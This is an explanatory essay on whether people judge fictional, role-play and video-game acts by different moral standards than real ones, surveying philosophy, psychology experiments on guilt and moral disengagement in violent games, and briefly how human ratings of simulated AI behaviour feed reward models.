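# Do people judge fictional and game actions by different moral standards than real ones?

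## What is judged when an act is fictional, and what a different standard would be

People morally judge acts that nobody really performed. They call a character in a novel cruel, or think a little less of a friend for what the friend does in a video game. Psychologists, philosophers of art and game studies researchers have asked whether people apply their ordinary moral standards in these cases or looser ones. The question now also matters for AI, because companies train AI systems partly on human ratings, and much of the behavior raters see takes place in a story, a role-play or a test.

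A man in a bar punches a stranger and breaks his nose. A character in a novel does the same to another character. Someone playing a video game presses a button, and the figure on the screen throws a punch. A novelist writing a scene decides that one character will punch another. English speakers can describe all four in nearly the same words, which can make it unclear what is being judged.

### Four objects of judgment

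Unlike a punch in a real bar fight, a fictional punch injures no real person. Someone who calls it wrong may be judging the character's act, the player's act, the audience's enjoyment of it or the author's choice to include it.

The character's act is the punch as it happens inside the story, where the victim is a person with a broken nose. Cecchinato (2023), in *Double-Standard Moralism*, calls this view of the act the internal perspective. A viewer who takes it asks how she should respond to Tony Soprano, the television mobster, if he were real and she lived in his world. Her answer then looks much like her answer for a real mobster. Cecchinato cites the philosopher Kendall Walton, who judges characters by the standards he uses in life and does not change his mind when an author disagrees. A viewer who takes the external perspective knows that Tony does not exist and asks whether it is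 all right to root for him. She can decide that it is and still hold that Tony does wrong in his own world.

A player's role falls between the character's and the viewer's, because the character throws a punch only when the player presses a button. *Role Playing and Playing Roles* (2004), based on about ninety hours of observation and forty interviews with players of fantasy role-playing games, describes how participants work to keep the person, the player and the persona separate. Someone whose persona punches an innkeeper can cheerfully talk about it the next day without admitting to any wrongdoing of their own.

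Judging an author's choice to write a punch is different from judging the punch, because the author may have written it in order to condemn it. Clavel-Vázquez (2022), in *On the Ethics of Imagination and Ethical-Aesthetic Value Interaction in Fiction*, distinguishes the attitudes a work expresses from those of the actual artist. Her opening example is *The Birth of a Nation*, which critics revile for presenting the Ku Klux Klan as a force for justice but praise for its technique. She argues that a work of fiction has ethical value only through attitudes that belong to actual people in a particular context. If she is right, a moral judgment of a scene must be a judgment of some actual person's attitudes. Philosophers such as Berys Gaut disagree and hold that critics can fault the work itself for the responses it invites.

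A case from November 2018, which the BBC reported in *Red Dead 2 suffragette clips deleted by YouTube*, shows how these objects can be judged separately. Players of Red Dead Redemption 2, a Western game, had posted videos in which they attacked a suffragette, a computer-controlled character who campaigns for votes for women. They beat her, shot at her and fed her to an alligator, and at least one clip drew more than a million views. Several commenters joked about being able to attack a "feminist". Critics faulted the decision to let players attack her at all. Elsewhere in the game, attacking suffragettes makes the player fail the mission, so the studio could have chosen differently. A person could consistently excuse the player, dislike the commenters and blame the studio.

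YouTube had to decide whether to host the recordings. When the BBC asked about ten clips, the company removed eight and left up one in which the player's character punches the woman unconscious. It drew the line between assault and killing, a distinction based on what happens inside the game. But YouTube soon restored several of the clips and called the removal a mistake, as HuffPost reported in *YouTube Removes Violent 'Red Dead Redemption 2' Suffragette Videos... Then Re-Adds Them*.

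### How a survey question slides

A survey question about a fictional act can leave it unclear which act participants are judging. In *Imagining wrong*, Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017) asked online participants about a man named Sam. In one version, Sam shouts at his girlfriend because she had no time to put on make-up. In another, he plays a video game and has his character shout at the character's girlfriend. Participants then answered questions such as "Is this action immoral?", and in the game version "this action" could mean the shouting or the playing. For the next experiment, the researchers kept the stories but asked whether it was blameworthy to do this in a video game, to watch it in a film or to imagine it, so that participants would rate the fictional act and not its real counterpart. The ratings then spread over a wider range, which is consistent with some people in the first experiment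 having rated the real act, though the comparison is loose because the participants were new.

Careful instructions do not fully solve this problem. In *Extending the Gamer's Dilemma*, Montefiore, Formosa and Polito (2024) gave 682 Americans a scene from a novel, a film, a video game or a choose-your-own-adventure book in which a character named Casey murders or sexually assaults a stranger. They told participants beforehand to judge the action as it happened in the fiction, not its real-world equivalent. But they then asked about a different act from Casey's, namely how acceptable it was for "you" to have made Casey do it, or to have watched or read about it.

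When participants explained their ratings, it emerged that the same question had led them to judge four different things. About 6% judged the act inside the story ("Murder is just wrong"). Roughly as many objected to enjoying or endorsing such an act, and a similar share discussed their own part in causing it, including one film viewer who pointed out that they could have fast-forwarded. Another participant declined to take a side without knowing the author's motives for including the scene. The 6% is probably an undercount, since it includes only people who wrote down what they were judging.

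### A changed verdict and a changed standard

A verdict is a person's judgment of a case, such as a wrongness rating from 1 to 7. A standard is the set of considerations behind the verdict and the weight the person gives to each. A person can reach very different verdicts on two cases while applying the same standard.

Researchers vary the frame to see whether people judge something different or apply a different standard. The frame is what a person has been told or can see about whether an act is real, fictional, part of a game, hypothetical or a simulation. The term comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it more broadly. *The Game Frame* (Deterding, 2009) describes Goffman's frame as a set of shared expectations about a type of situation, maintained by cues at its edges. Frames can nest, and two people can frame the same situation differently. For example, an actor who throws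 a punch while filming in the street sees it as work, but a passer-by who hasn't noticed the camera sees an assault.

A very simple model keeps verdict and standard apart. Suppose a person cares about two things, how much harm an act does and what it shows about the moral character of whoever did it:

wrongness = (weight × harm) + (weight × what the act shows about character)

There is some reason to choose these two. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla draw on earlier research in which acts that injure people seem bad because of their consequences, while other acts, such as violence towards a cat, seem bad mainly because of what they reveal about the person. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

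| Act under judgment | Harm × weight | Character × weight | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real punch | 6 × 0.8 | 4 × 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Player's punch | 0 × 0.8 | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fictional character's punch, same standard | 6 × 0.8 | 4 × 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Fictional character's punch, lower weight on harm | 6 × 0.3 | 4 × 0.4 | 3.4 |

The same standard produces a judgment of the player that is six points milder than the judgment of the man in the bar, because nobody got hurt and pressing a button is weak evidence about a person. Inside the novel's story, the victim suffers as much as the stranger in the bar did, so a reader who applies her everyday standard to the character's act should give it 6.4, as Walton would. If she gives it 3.4 because she now weights harm at 0.3 instead of 0.8, her standard has changed.

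We can't tell from the 3.4 alone which of these happened. A reader who kept the weight at 0.8 but pictured a milder injury, with harm at 2.25, would give the same number. So would a reader who had started rating some mixture of the character's punch and her own enjoyment. To show that the standard changed, a researcher has to measure the inputs as well as the verdict, then check whether the same inputs count for less when the act is fictional.

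Judgments of the act are hard to separate from judgments of the person. In one of Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's experiments, answers about the two correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers had to merge them. In their last experiment, whose cases included a punch in the face, they asked about particular traits, such as fairness and empathy, and whether Sam had played the scene because he really wanted to get into a fight and punch another man.

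Philosophers do not all count the same things as a different standard. Cecchinato defends what he calls a double standard, on which moral norms apply to fiction but are more permissive there than in real life, because fictional events have different consequences. He imagines a Voodoo Video Game, in which an evil scientist has created a planet of real people and makes each of them suffer whatever happens to the characters in a popular violent game. He argues that players who know this must be as careful with the characters as they would be with anyone else. In the model's terms, the scientist has raised harm from 0 to 6 and left the weights unchanged, so Cecchinato's double standard is a single standard with different inputs. He could fairly reply that a rule such as "do not kill" binds people in life and not in ordinary games, and that this is what most people mean by a standard. But on that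 usage almost any difference in verdict counts as a difference in standard, so an experiment would be almost certain to find one.

Moral judgments may depend on more than harm and character. A harm violation is an act, such as the punch, that people condemn mainly because it injures or wrongs another person. A purity violation is one they condemn as degrading or unnatural even though it hurts no one else. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's examples include consensual incest between siblings and sex with a dead chicken.

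Psychologists dispute whether purity is a separate moral consideration. Some hold that people who condemn a harmless act have assumed a victim, perhaps nature, society or the person who did it. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla asked participants to rate harm to different victims on a seven-point scale. Participants saw more harm to other people than to the self or nature in the harm violations (3.34 against 2.26), and more harm to the self or nature than to other people in the purity violations (3.28 against 2.19). These results fit both the view that purity is separate and the view that it is perceived harm to the self or nature.

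*Moral Judgments of COVID-19 Social Distancing Violations* (Rosenfeld and Tomiyama, 2021) came closer to estimating the weights. Across five experiments with 2,944 American adults, condemnation of people who broke distancing rules was more strongly related to perceived harm than to perceived impurity. All of those cases were in one frame, though, so a test for a changed standard would need the same comparison for the same acts in a novel or a game.

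### Human ratings of AI behavior

Preference feedback consists of human ratings or comparisons of AI outputs that developers use to train a model. Typically a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring one. Under a common formula, a gap of one point means about a 73% chance. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. Much of the behavior that people rate is simulated, meaning that it has no effect outside the exercise. Some of it is fiction, because users ask chatbots for stories and role-play. Developers also build practice environments, so that they can test how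 a system handles a bank account without giving it a real one, and write scenarios for dangerous situations that seldom come up in ordinary use. A comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, so it doesn't show why she marked down a story in which a villain throws a punch. She may have disapproved of the villain or of the AI's choice to write the scene, or she may have disliked reading it.

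### Three positions

There are three main accounts of what happens to moral judgment when the frame changes from real to fictional.

One view is that play and fiction suspend ordinary morality. Montefiore and Formosa (2022), in *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma*, call this the amoralist view and connect it with the "magic circle", the idea that play takes place in a space with its own rules, set apart from ordinary life.

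Another view is that players carry ordinary morality into games. In the researcher Tilo Hartmann's model, players intuitively perceive game characters as social beings, but can enjoy hurting them because games provide cues for moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for ways of thinking that let people break their own moral standards without guilt.

The remaining position is that the standard stays the same and the thing judged changes. A "fictive pass" is the reduction in condemnation an act receives because someone only imagined, watched or played it. On this view, any such reduction comes from the inputs to the judgment, not from the weights people give them.

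## The view that play and fiction suspend ordinary morality

### The magic circle

In *Homo Ludens* (1949; first published in Dutch in 1938), the historian Johan Huizinga argued that play stands apart from ordinary life and lies outside the opposition of good and evil. He wrote that players share a sense of withdrawing from the world and "rejecting the usual norms" (quoted in Labaree, 2021, *Johan Huizinga on the Centrality of Play*). He used the term "temporary worlds" for places where special rules hold, such as the card table, the stage, the tennis court and the magic circle.

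The same list includes the court of justice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that morality stops at the boundary. A courtroom has its own rules about who may speak and when, and a lawyer may argue for a client she believes is guilty. But a judge who takes a bribe does wrong by ordinary standards as well as by the court's.

The phrase became a theory of games much later. It appears only six times in the English translation of the book, and the game designer Eric Zimmerman admits in *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle* that he and Katie Salen "more or less invented the concept" for their 2004 textbook, *Rules of Play*. He illustrates it with the chess set in his apartment. When he and a visitor chat over coffee, they can knock the pieces about without caring. Once they start a game, it matters a great deal whether a piece stands in the middle of its square and which of them may move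 it.

That is a claim about meaning. It becomes a claim about morality only if one adds that the new meaning leaves nothing to judge by ordinary moral standards.

### A killing without a victim

Amoralists about video games have an argument for that extra step. Montefiore and Formosa illustrate it with a player who runs over a pedestrian in Grand Theft Auto V, and who has done nothing except move pixels around on a screen. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

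1. A person deserves blame for an act only if it harms or wrongs someone, or if she meant it to or carelessly risked it.
2. A virtual killing harms no one, because the victim does not exist.
3. The player knows this, so she neither intends harm nor risks it.
4. There is therefore nothing to blame her for.

The third step matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a woman believes she is steering an armed drone over a real village. She fires into a crowded market, then learns that she was using a training simulator. Nobody died, but most people would think very badly of her. She differs from an ordinary player in that she believed she was firing at real people.

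Critics often challenge the second step by pointing to effects outside the game. Montefiore and Formosa accept that violent games increase aggression, but add that the effect is not large and that other influences may outweigh it. An amoralist can accept all of this, because it doesn't make the killing in the game a separate wrong. If two hours of a shooter leave a man short-tempered with his children, he is to blame for how he treats them, and perhaps for playing when he knows how it affects him. The same would be true if staying up too late had made him short-tempered.

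The first step is more exposed, since many people who shrug at virtual murder object to virtual child molestation, which has no victim either.

Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that play suspends ordinary morality. They apply the everyday principle that acts are wrong because of harm or the intention to harm to a case that has neither. Anyone who thinks play changes the standard itself needs cases in which a real person gets hurt or deceived and people excuse it anyway.

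### What the players agreed to

Games allow many acts that would usually be wrong elsewhere, and few people think the players who lose out have a moral complaint. A poker player bets heavily on a worthless hand to mislead the others, who may lose money as a result. A rugby player drives his shoulder into an opponent who is running past him. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The rules don't make them keep their word, so a good player may promise to defend a neighbor she is about to invade.

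The usual explanation for why bluffing in poker is acceptable is that the players agreed to it. According to Stenros's *In Defence of a Magic Circle*, the philosopher Bernard Suits held that players accept a game's rules because doing so makes the game possible. Poker would hardly be poker without bluffing, so anyone who plays gives up the right to honest betting. Games are treated similarly in law. Stenros cites the legal scholar Greg Lastowka, who points out that the law accepts violence in a boxing ring and that courts do not review referees' decisions.

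Some role-players extend the agreement to how they judge one another. In 1997 the Finnish hobbyist Toni Sihvonen described a "role-playing contract", under which nobody may draw conclusions about a player from what her character does. He thought players who trusted it would dare to do things in character that they would otherwise find awkward or strange.

Whether any of this amounts to a different standard is debatable, because people also waive ordinary protections outside games. A patient lets a surgeon cut her open, and a man who volunteers for a conjuring trick can't complain that the conjuror misled him. If consent already counts in everyday morality, a rugby tackle is permissible for much the same reason as an operation, so it doesn't require a different standard. Better evidence for a separate standard would come from how people reason about games and ordinary life, or from how they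 judge conduct that the players haven't agreed to.

### Bracketed morality in sport

Bredemeier and Shields (1984), in *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, compared the levels of moral reasoning people used in discussing hypothetical dilemmas set in sport and in everyday life. Their 120 participants were basketball players, swimmers and nonathletes from high schools and colleges. In this and later work, the researchers found some evidence that people reason more egocentrically about sport, a pattern they called "bracketed morality". Kavussanu and Ring (2021), in *Bracketed Morality in Adolescent Football Players*, note that the pattern appeared in nonathletes as well as athletes.

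Moral reasoning in these studies means the criteria people use to resolve a moral conflict, which is close to what a standard is, so the finding is better evidence of a changed standard than a difference in wrongness ratings would be. The nonathletes' answers also suggest that people share an idea of what sport permits, whether or not they play it. Bredemeier later studied children aged 10 to 13 at a summer sports camp, and only the older ones reasoned more egocentrically about sport, which fits the idea that children have to learn that sport has its own morality. Still, some of the gap may come from what was at stake in each story rather than from whether it took place on a basketball court or at home.

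The evidence on behavior is more mixed. In *Bracketed Morality Revisited*, two samples of student athletes (331 and 372 people) reported more antisocial behavior toward opponents than toward fellow students, but also more helpful behavior toward teammates. Kavussanu and Ring asked adolescent soccer players how often they had done things such as criticizing a teammate, trying to injure an opponent or deliberately hurting a classmate. Girls reported treating opponents worse than classmates at every age. Boys did so only from mid-adolescence, and the youngest boys reported behaving better toward opponents than toward classmates.

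Players become kinder to their teammates, which would be odd if sport simply suspended morality. Trying to injure an opponent is against the rules of soccer, so consent can't excuse it. Kavussanu and Ring found that differences in moral disengagement accounted statistically for the differences in antisocial behavior. They suggest that players find excuses more easily in sport because they can shift responsibility to a coach or to teammates who pressured them.

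This favors moral disengagement over bracketed morality as an explanation. The dissertation *Not Just a (Morally) Dumb Jock* describes bracketed morality as an alternative code that puts one's own goals ahead of other people's welfare and rights. An athlete who had really adopted that code would have no guilt to escape through moral disengagement. But the soccer data are self-reports from a single point in time, and players could have made their excuses afterwards.

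### "Just a game" and the appeal of villains

Players of violent video games often talk as if morality doesn't apply to what they do in the game. Christoph Klimmt and colleagues interviewed ten players for a 2006 paper, and the players called the violence "just a game". They may have meant that there is nothing to judge, or they may have been telling themselves this so that qualms wouldn't spoil their fun. *Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020) summarizes Klimmt's theory of "moral management", which leans toward the second reading. The theory holds that players protect their enjoyment either through moral disengagement or by reminding themselves that none of it is real. Ten interviews can show that players use the phrase, but not how many of them felt qualms.

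People do seem more comfortable resembling a bad person when that person is fictional. Earlier research had found that people avoid comparing themselves with bad people who are like them. In *Can Bad Be Good?*, Krause and Rucker tested whether this holds for fictional villains. They used data from a website where about 232,000 registered users had described their own personalities and become fans of characters. The more strongly a character showed a trait, the larger the share of that character's fans who had it. This was as true of villains as of heroes.

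They then ran five experiments on 1,685 people in all, and Kellogg Insight's *When Do We Identify with the Bad Guy?* (2020) describes two of them. In one, 100 students rated how likely various quizzes were to make someone uncomfortable. A quiz about which real villain you most resemble scored 4.92 out of 7, and one about fictional villains scored 3.81. In the other, 397 people read a text message from a friend recommending a film. Some saw a version which added that the villain, Sam, was uncannily like them. In half the conditions, the researchers made the comparison feel risky by having participants first read a report that people who are alike in one way tend to be alike in others, and then imagine watching the film on a first date. Everyone then rated their interest in the film from 1 to 7.

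| Situation | Told the film is good | Also told the villain is like them |
|---|---|---|
| Watching alone, no report | 3.99 | 4.42 |
| First date, after the report | 3.40 | 2.77 |

The film was equally fictional in both situations, yet the resemblance attracted people in one and put them off in the other, so fictionality alone did not make Sam safe to resemble. It also mattered whether somebody might hold the resemblance against them, although the experiment changed the date and the report together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The result fits Sihvonen's contract, in which a player relies on other people not to draw conclusions. It is weaker evidence about moral standards, because participants rated discomfort and interest, and someone can be eager to watch Sam while condemning everything he does.

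### When the other player is real

The no-victim argument no longer holds once other people are playing. Consalvo (2009), in *There is No Magic Circle*, describes an evening in the online fantasy game Final Fantasy XI when a crowd slapped, poked and shouted at a character called Kofgood. They were angry with the person playing him, who they believed was selling the game's currency for real money, against the publisher's rules, and ruining the economy for everyone else.

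Cheating is also a problem for the argument from consent. A chess player who moves a piece while her opponent is distracted gains an advantage only because he is keeping to the rules. He agreed to play chess, and what she is doing isn't part of the game. The rules of chess can't explain why she should have kept to the agreement, because the question is why she should follow those rules. The explanation has to come from the ordinary expectation that people do what they have agreed to do. Consent can therefore license a bluff or a tackle only if at least this part of ordinary morality still applies during play.

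One of Consalvo's interviewees, Paul, seems to have accepted this. He excused his cheating in a multiplayer game by saying that all the other players cheated too and nobody was fooled. Often, though, players don't know what the others have agreed to. A program, the WoW Glider, could play World of Warcraft automatically, killing monsters and collecting loot while the player did something else. Some people might use it to skip levels they had already played several times, and others to build up characters for sale. Players without it could resent the automated characters for taking resources, or welcome them for clearing dangerous monsters. The game's developer, Blizzard, treated the program as cheating and sued its makers.

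Designers sometimes settle a dispute by changing the rules. Moeller gives the example of Pro Evolution Soccer, where players could protect their online ranking by quitting a match, until the 2009 edition penalized quitting early.

Harassment is a simpler case, because a woman who joins an online shooter agrees to let strangers shoot her character, but not to hear them insult her own race through a headset. Whether breaking a promise is acceptable depends on what was promised. A Diplomacy player is free to promise support for an attack and then help the defender. But saying "it was part of the game" is a poor defense if she wins an ally by promising to repay money she owes him in real life and then keeps it.

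Other games involve little pretense from the start. Stenros discusses what the researcher Cindy Poremba calls "brink play", such as spin the bottle. The kiss is real, and people join in for the chance of one, but they can still use "we were just playing" as an alibi.

### A boundary that players negotiate

Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life still apply inside games, alongside other rules and in competition with them. The anthropologist Thomas Malaby, who studied backgammon gamblers in Greece, likewise argues that any game can have consequences for its players, and that it can affect their status and relationships even when no money is involved.

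Zimmerman replies that the critics are attacking a view nobody holds. He points out that two friends who play chess bring their friendship to the board, and that Huizinga closed his book by arguing against a strict separation of games from life. Stenros treats the circle as a social contract that players negotiate, with a porous boundary. He distinguishes it from a player's playful state of mind and from a physical arena such as a tennis court, which remains when nobody is playing. Under the contract, players should treat the game as separate from the rest of their lives, but he acknowledges that they often don't.

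This reply makes the magic circle easier to defend but much less useful to an amoralist. If players set the boundary, what they may do to one another depends on what they have agreed, and their agreement can restrict as well as permit. Woods (2009), writing about board games, treats the circle as a constraint on players, with many unstated rules. A ruthless betrayal might be welcome at a Diplomacy tournament but spoil a family holiday. Someone who says "it's only a game" is appealing to the agreement, and the other player can answer that she never agreed to that kind of play.

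A person playing alone has nobody to negotiate with. Stenros notes that society still recognizes solo games as places of special meaning, but this recognition isn't consent, and a computer-controlled pedestrian can't consent. The amoralist's case for solo games therefore depends entirely on there being no victim, which means it relies on the everyday principle that harm is what makes an act wrong.

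## The view that players carry ordinary morality into games

People playing alone may feel bad about what they did in a game, even though it had no real victim. "By the Book", a mission in Grand Theft Auto V, has the player torture a man, and many players wrote online that it left them uncomfortable or disgusted. "No Russian", a mission in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, puts the player among terrorists who massacre civilians at an airport, and it caused similar controversy. Most of the other missions in both games are violent too, yet players argue about them far less. If play suspended morality altogether, it would be hard to explain why these two missions bothered people so much more than the rest.

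Hartmann proposes that players bring their usual moral standards into games, and that designers normally give them reasons not to feel guilty. He takes these reasons from Bandura's work on moral disengagement.

### Eight ways to avoid guilt

Bandura asked how people with ordinary consciences can take part in cruelty, for instance in war. He argued that the prospect of guilt usually holds them back, but only when something activates it. He described eight ways of thinking that keep it from being activated, each of which has a counterpart in games.

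Some forms of moral disengagement make a violent act look better. Moral justification presents the violence as serving a higher purpose, as when the player in Halo 3 is a soldier fighting aliens who mean to exterminate humanity. Euphemistic labeling gives the violence a milder name. For example, a captain in Modern Warfare 2 tells the player to "take out" enemy soldiers. Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse, so that shooting a guard at a torture site seems mild next to the torture.

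Other mechanisms reduce the player's own part in the harm. With displacement of responsibility, an authority takes the blame, and the player is only carrying out the mission. With diffusion of responsibility, a group shares the blame, and the player can think that the rest of the squad was shooting too. With disregard or distortion of consequences, the results stay out of sight because targets fall far away or their bodies vanish after a few seconds.

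The last two concern the victim. Dehumanization presents the victim as less than a person, either a monster or one of many identical soldiers with no name or history. Attribution of blame presents the violence as the victim's own fault, perhaps through a voice-over saying that the enemy got what they deserved.

Klimmt and colleagues count "just a game" as a ninth mechanism of moral disengagement, in addition to Bandura's eight. Unlike most excuses, it is true, and a real soldier could not use it, though he could use any of the other eight.

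These features are common. Hartmann's *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model* cites a content analysis of 189 popular military shooters. It found that 64% were set in the Second World War, where most players already know which side is in the right, and about 7% dealt with the war on terror. The games usually left out suffering and civilian deaths. In Hartmann's own analysis of leading shooters, distorted consequences, dehumanization and moral justification were the most frequent of the eight. Because these analyses cover only what the games contain, experiments are needed to show whether any of it affects how players feel.

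### Hartmann's model

In the first of the model's four steps, Hartmann argues, players automatically perceive game characters as social beings with minds of their own. They know the characters aren't real, and say so if asked. But eyes, movement that seems to start from within, and behavior that responds to their own are enough to make people see something as alive. Hartmann points to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants reported feeling as if they were hurting a computer-generated character even though they knew this was impossible.

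People think they owe decent treatment to beings that can think and feel, so a player who sees a character as such a being will tend to feel she owes it the same. Hurting the character for no good reason should then make her feel guilty, which spoils the fun. Since most designers want players to enjoy themselves, they supply cues for moral disengagement, which let the player enjoy violence that would otherwise have troubled her.

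Hartmann limits the model to games that people play for fun, but some designers want the player to feel bad. In Spec Ops: The Line, for example, the player fires white phosphorus at enemy troops and then has to look at what it did to them.

Hartmann expects players to react less strongly than they would in real life. In one experiment he cites, people faced an aggressive outburst from either a virtual character or a real person. Both caused stress, but the real person caused much more. Hartmann thinks the feeling has the same source in both cases and that knowing the character is artificial dampens it. People might react less strongly because they give harm less weight or because they perceive less harm, and measuring stress doesn't show which.

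### Experiments on guilt

Hartmann and Vorderer (2010), in *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, tested the model in two 2×2 experiments, which varied two factors independently and compared the four combinations. The results of the first mostly went against the model. Players felt no less guilt when their opponents looked nonhuman or were to blame for something. Only familiarity with the game made a difference, as players who knew it felt less guilty and enjoyed it more.

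In the second experiment, participants played a modified version of the military shooter Operation Flashpoint. An opening film showed a camp where paramilitaries tortured and murdered innocent people. Some participants then played a United Nations soldier attacking the camp, and others a paramilitary defending it. Players felt less guilt if they had the just cause, perceived less mayhem, or thought of the situation as just a game or just an experiment. Showing the consequences of the violence in a distorted way had no effect. A 2×2 design allows only two manipulations, so the measures of perceived mayhem and the "just a game" thought presumably came from players' own reports. If so, the guilt may have come first, since someone who feels bad about a massacre is likely to remember more of it.

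Across both experiments, direct tests supported one of Bandura's mechanisms (moral justification) but not three others (dehumanization, attribution of blame and distortion of consequences). Hartmann's 2017 article describes more support for the model. It cites the same paper as evidence that players felt guiltier about shooting opponents who had done little wrong, and that the portrayal of consequences matters, although the original abstract reports no effect for either.

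Other evidence gives dehumanization more support. Hartmann describes a 2011 experiment by Lin in which players who fought monsters felt less guilt and shame, and more enjoyment, than players who fought humans. In *Cognitive Load in Video Games*, Krcmar and Eden found that the degree to which players perceived their opponents as human predicted their guilt. Perhaps players' reactions depend on whether they see the opponent as a person, and changing the opponent's costume doesn't always change that.

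Hartmann, Toz and Brandon (2010) reanalyzed the torture-camp data and found that playing the unjust side increased guilt especially among more empathic participants. In a new experiment, they told some players about the people they were going to shoot, including their names, jobs, family status and tastes. These players felt guiltier than those who shot strangers, and the effect was again stronger among more empathic players.

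Other researchers have replicated the effect of a just or unjust cause. In *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues, 2014), 185 American students either played a game or did a memory task. The players spent about ten minutes as either a terrorist or a UN soldier. The others wrote a short paragraph about a time they had felt particularly guilty, or about an ordinary day. For *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt*, Huang-Isherwood and Peña (2021) built a game about a robbery at a luxury department store, in which 179 students played either a gang member shooting at police or a police officer shooting at gang members. The table gives average guilt in each group and Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Only the *d* values are comparable between the two studies, because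 the studies used different response scales.

| Study | Guiltier group | Comparison group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grizzard and colleagues, game | Terrorist: 4.55 | UN soldier: 3.24 | 0.51 |
| Grizzard and colleagues, memory | Guilty memory: 5.79 | Ordinary day: 3.75 | 1.13 |
| Huang-Isherwood and Peña | Gang member: 2.51 | Police officer: 1.90 | 0.53 |

Both studies found an effect of about half a standard deviation, which is respectable for ten or fifteen minutes of play. Huang-Isherwood and Peña had planned for an effect of about 0.30, which they describe as similar to Hartmann and Vorderer's. But players didn't feel very guilty in absolute terms. Those who played terrorists in Grizzard's study scored only 0.8 points higher than people who had just described an ordinary day, and those who played gang members averaged below the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale.

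Many of Grizzard's players also seem to have paid little attention to the story. Thirty of the 98 could not correctly say afterwards which side they had been on, and the researchers excluded them. In Huang-Isherwood and Peña's study, 97% of those playing gang members and 88% of those playing police officers remembered their role. But 85% of the participants were women, and most had little experience with shooters. That may matter because Hartmann and colleagues, in a survey of 444 people, linked men's heavier use of violent games to lower empathy and a greater readiness to justify physical violence.

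Grizzard and colleagues also hypothesized that guilt from a game would make people more alert to real moral issues. They gave all participants a questionnaire about five moral concerns. Among the players, guilt correlated with concern for care (0.28) and fairness (0.35), the two that killing innocent people violates, but not significantly with concern for loyalty, authority or purity. The researchers concluded that guilt had heightened the players' concern for care and fairness.

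The data support a weaker claim. The study randomly assigned players to the terrorist role, but it did not randomly assign guilt. The role barely correlated with care (0.07) or fairness (0.13), so playing a terrorist did not detectably make people more concerned about either. Players who already cared about others may instead have felt worse about shooting them. Grizzard and colleagues reply that an earlier study measured moral concerns before play and found almost no correlation between those concerns and later guilt. But that study used a different game, in which players could choose how to behave, so caring players could have avoided guilt by doing nothing they would regret.

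### Why guilt fades

If familiarity reduces guilt, regular players should feel less of it than the students who usually take part in these experiments. Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2017), in *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games’ Ability to Elicit Guilt*, tested the effect of familiarity over five days. For four days, participants played versions of one violent game, some always as a UN soldier and others always as a terrorist, and the game produced less guilt as the days went by. On the fifth day, everyone played a terrorist in a game that was new to them, and those who had previously played as terrorists felt less guilty than those who had played as UN soldiers.

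The researchers interpret this as emotional desensitization that carries over from one game to another. But the last day's result could also be due to contrast. Players who had spent four days as UN soldiers, on the right side, might have felt worse about switching to the wrong side than a newcomer would about playing on it. A group that played only on the fifth day would help separate the two explanations.

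Grizzard was unsure why guilt fades, but he offered two explanations in PsyPost's *Violent video games eventually lose their ability to produce guilt in gamers* (2016). Repeated play may deaden people to anything that would normally make them feel guilty. Or they may learn to ignore the parts of a scene that don't help them win, as a chess player takes a pawn without thinking about a foot soldier's death.

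The two explanations have different implications for moral standards. If players go numb, harm counts for less to them, and this should show up in how they respond to real suffering. If they have learned to see characters as pawns, they no longer perceive anyone being harmed, and their standard can be unchanged. There is some evidence against numbness. Lengersdorff and colleagues had mentally healthy adults play a violent game for a few hours and found no significant influence on their empathy, according to Neuroscience News' *Violent Video Games Do Not Diminish Empathy*. They criticized earlier studies for testing people straight after play, which makes a passing effect hard to distinguish from a lasting one. Their own result doesn't rule out numbness after years of play.

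Wagener and Melzer (2024), in *Game Violence and Moral Distress*, studied distress, a broader reaction than guilt. In an online experiment with 313 people, those who watched a clip of a violent game or read a violent text felt more moral distress than those who watched a nonviolent video. In the laboratory, 69 people played a violent or a nonviolent version of a game, and the violent version caused more distress. More experienced players generally felt less distress. This may be because distress fades with repeated play, or because people whom violence doesn't bother are more likely to take up gaming.

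Wagener and Melzer also measured four unpleasant personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and everyday sadism. These traits made no difference to the effect of violence on people who only watched or read, but among people who played, those low in the traits found the violence more distressing. This may be because players react to having committed the violence as well as to seeing it. But the laboratory group was small for detecting such a difference, and no single experiment compared watching with playing.

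### Choosing between good and evil

Players feel guilt in response to a role the game has given them, but when they can choose how to behave, their choices show whether they follow their own moral standards. In a 2012 study that Hartmann discusses, Weaver and Lewis recorded people playing the opening act of Fallout 3, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. Most made moral decisions and treated the characters much as they would treat real people.

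In another 2012 study that Hartmann cites, Sven Joeckel and colleagues came closer to testing whether players use their own standards. They first found out which moral concerns mattered most to each participant, then presented game situations in which participants could respect or violate a particular concern. Participants more often respected a concern that mattered to them, and chose the two options about equally often when it didn't. If players had set aside their morality, their real priorities should not have predicted their choices.

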